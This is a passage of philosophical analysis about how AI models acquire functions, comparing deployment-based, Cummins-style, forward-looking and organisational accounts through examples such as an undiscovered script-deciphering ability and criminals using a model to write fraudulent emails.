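Suppose a model can decipher an ancient script, but nobody has asked it to or suspects that it can. On the deployment account, this ability has no function, because nobody designed, deployed or used the model for it. The Roman concrete example doesn't show otherwise, because the Romans did want their concrete to withstand the sea, even though they didn't know how it did so. An undiscovered ability is more like the sea resistance of a batch used only in the mountains. The minerals in that batch could form the same plates, but they wouldn't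 have the function of resisting seawater.

People can also use an ability without noticing it. A user may paste in a report full of its author's own abbreviations and ask for a summary. If the model works out the abbreviations from context, that ability contributes to the summary and so has a deployment function. Which abilities have functions therefore depends heavily on how broadly we describe what people use a model for. If a company deploys a chatbot "to answer any question", deciphering the script might count as part of that purpose before anyone discovers the ability. We could count only the tasks that people actually use the model for or specifically intend it to do, so that the account doesn't give a function to every possible answer.

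On Cummins's theory, the mechanisms behind an undiscovered ability have functions as soon as somebody analyses the ability correctly. On a forward-looking account, the ability has a function if it would help keep the model in use under normal conditions. On the organisational account, it has a function only once it helps sustain the company that runs the model.

Abilities that users want but developers don't are another problem for the definition, which counts what people design, deploy *or* use a system for. If criminals use a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, although its developers trained it to refuse such requests, the model has the functions of both writing these emails and refusing to write them. When it refuses, its components that recognise fraud do what the developers want, but the model fails at what the criminals use it for.

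One solution would be to let developers' purposes override users' purposes. But then a use the makers never intended could not give an object a function, even if everyone relied on it. Cummins suggested in passing that standard use can confer a function, as when someone regularly sharpens knives on a certain stone. This rule would exclude one criminal's single attempt but not widespread fraud.

It seems better to say whose purpose a function serves. If a screwdriver snaps while a burglar is forcing a window, it has failed the burglar, but the manufacturer need not accept that it was defective. Similarly, we can say that writing fraudulent emails is a function of the model for the criminals and a failure of its safeguards for the developers. Deployment functions are then relative, like Cummins's functions, but to the purposes of people who make or use the model rather than to a researcher's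 choice of what to explain.
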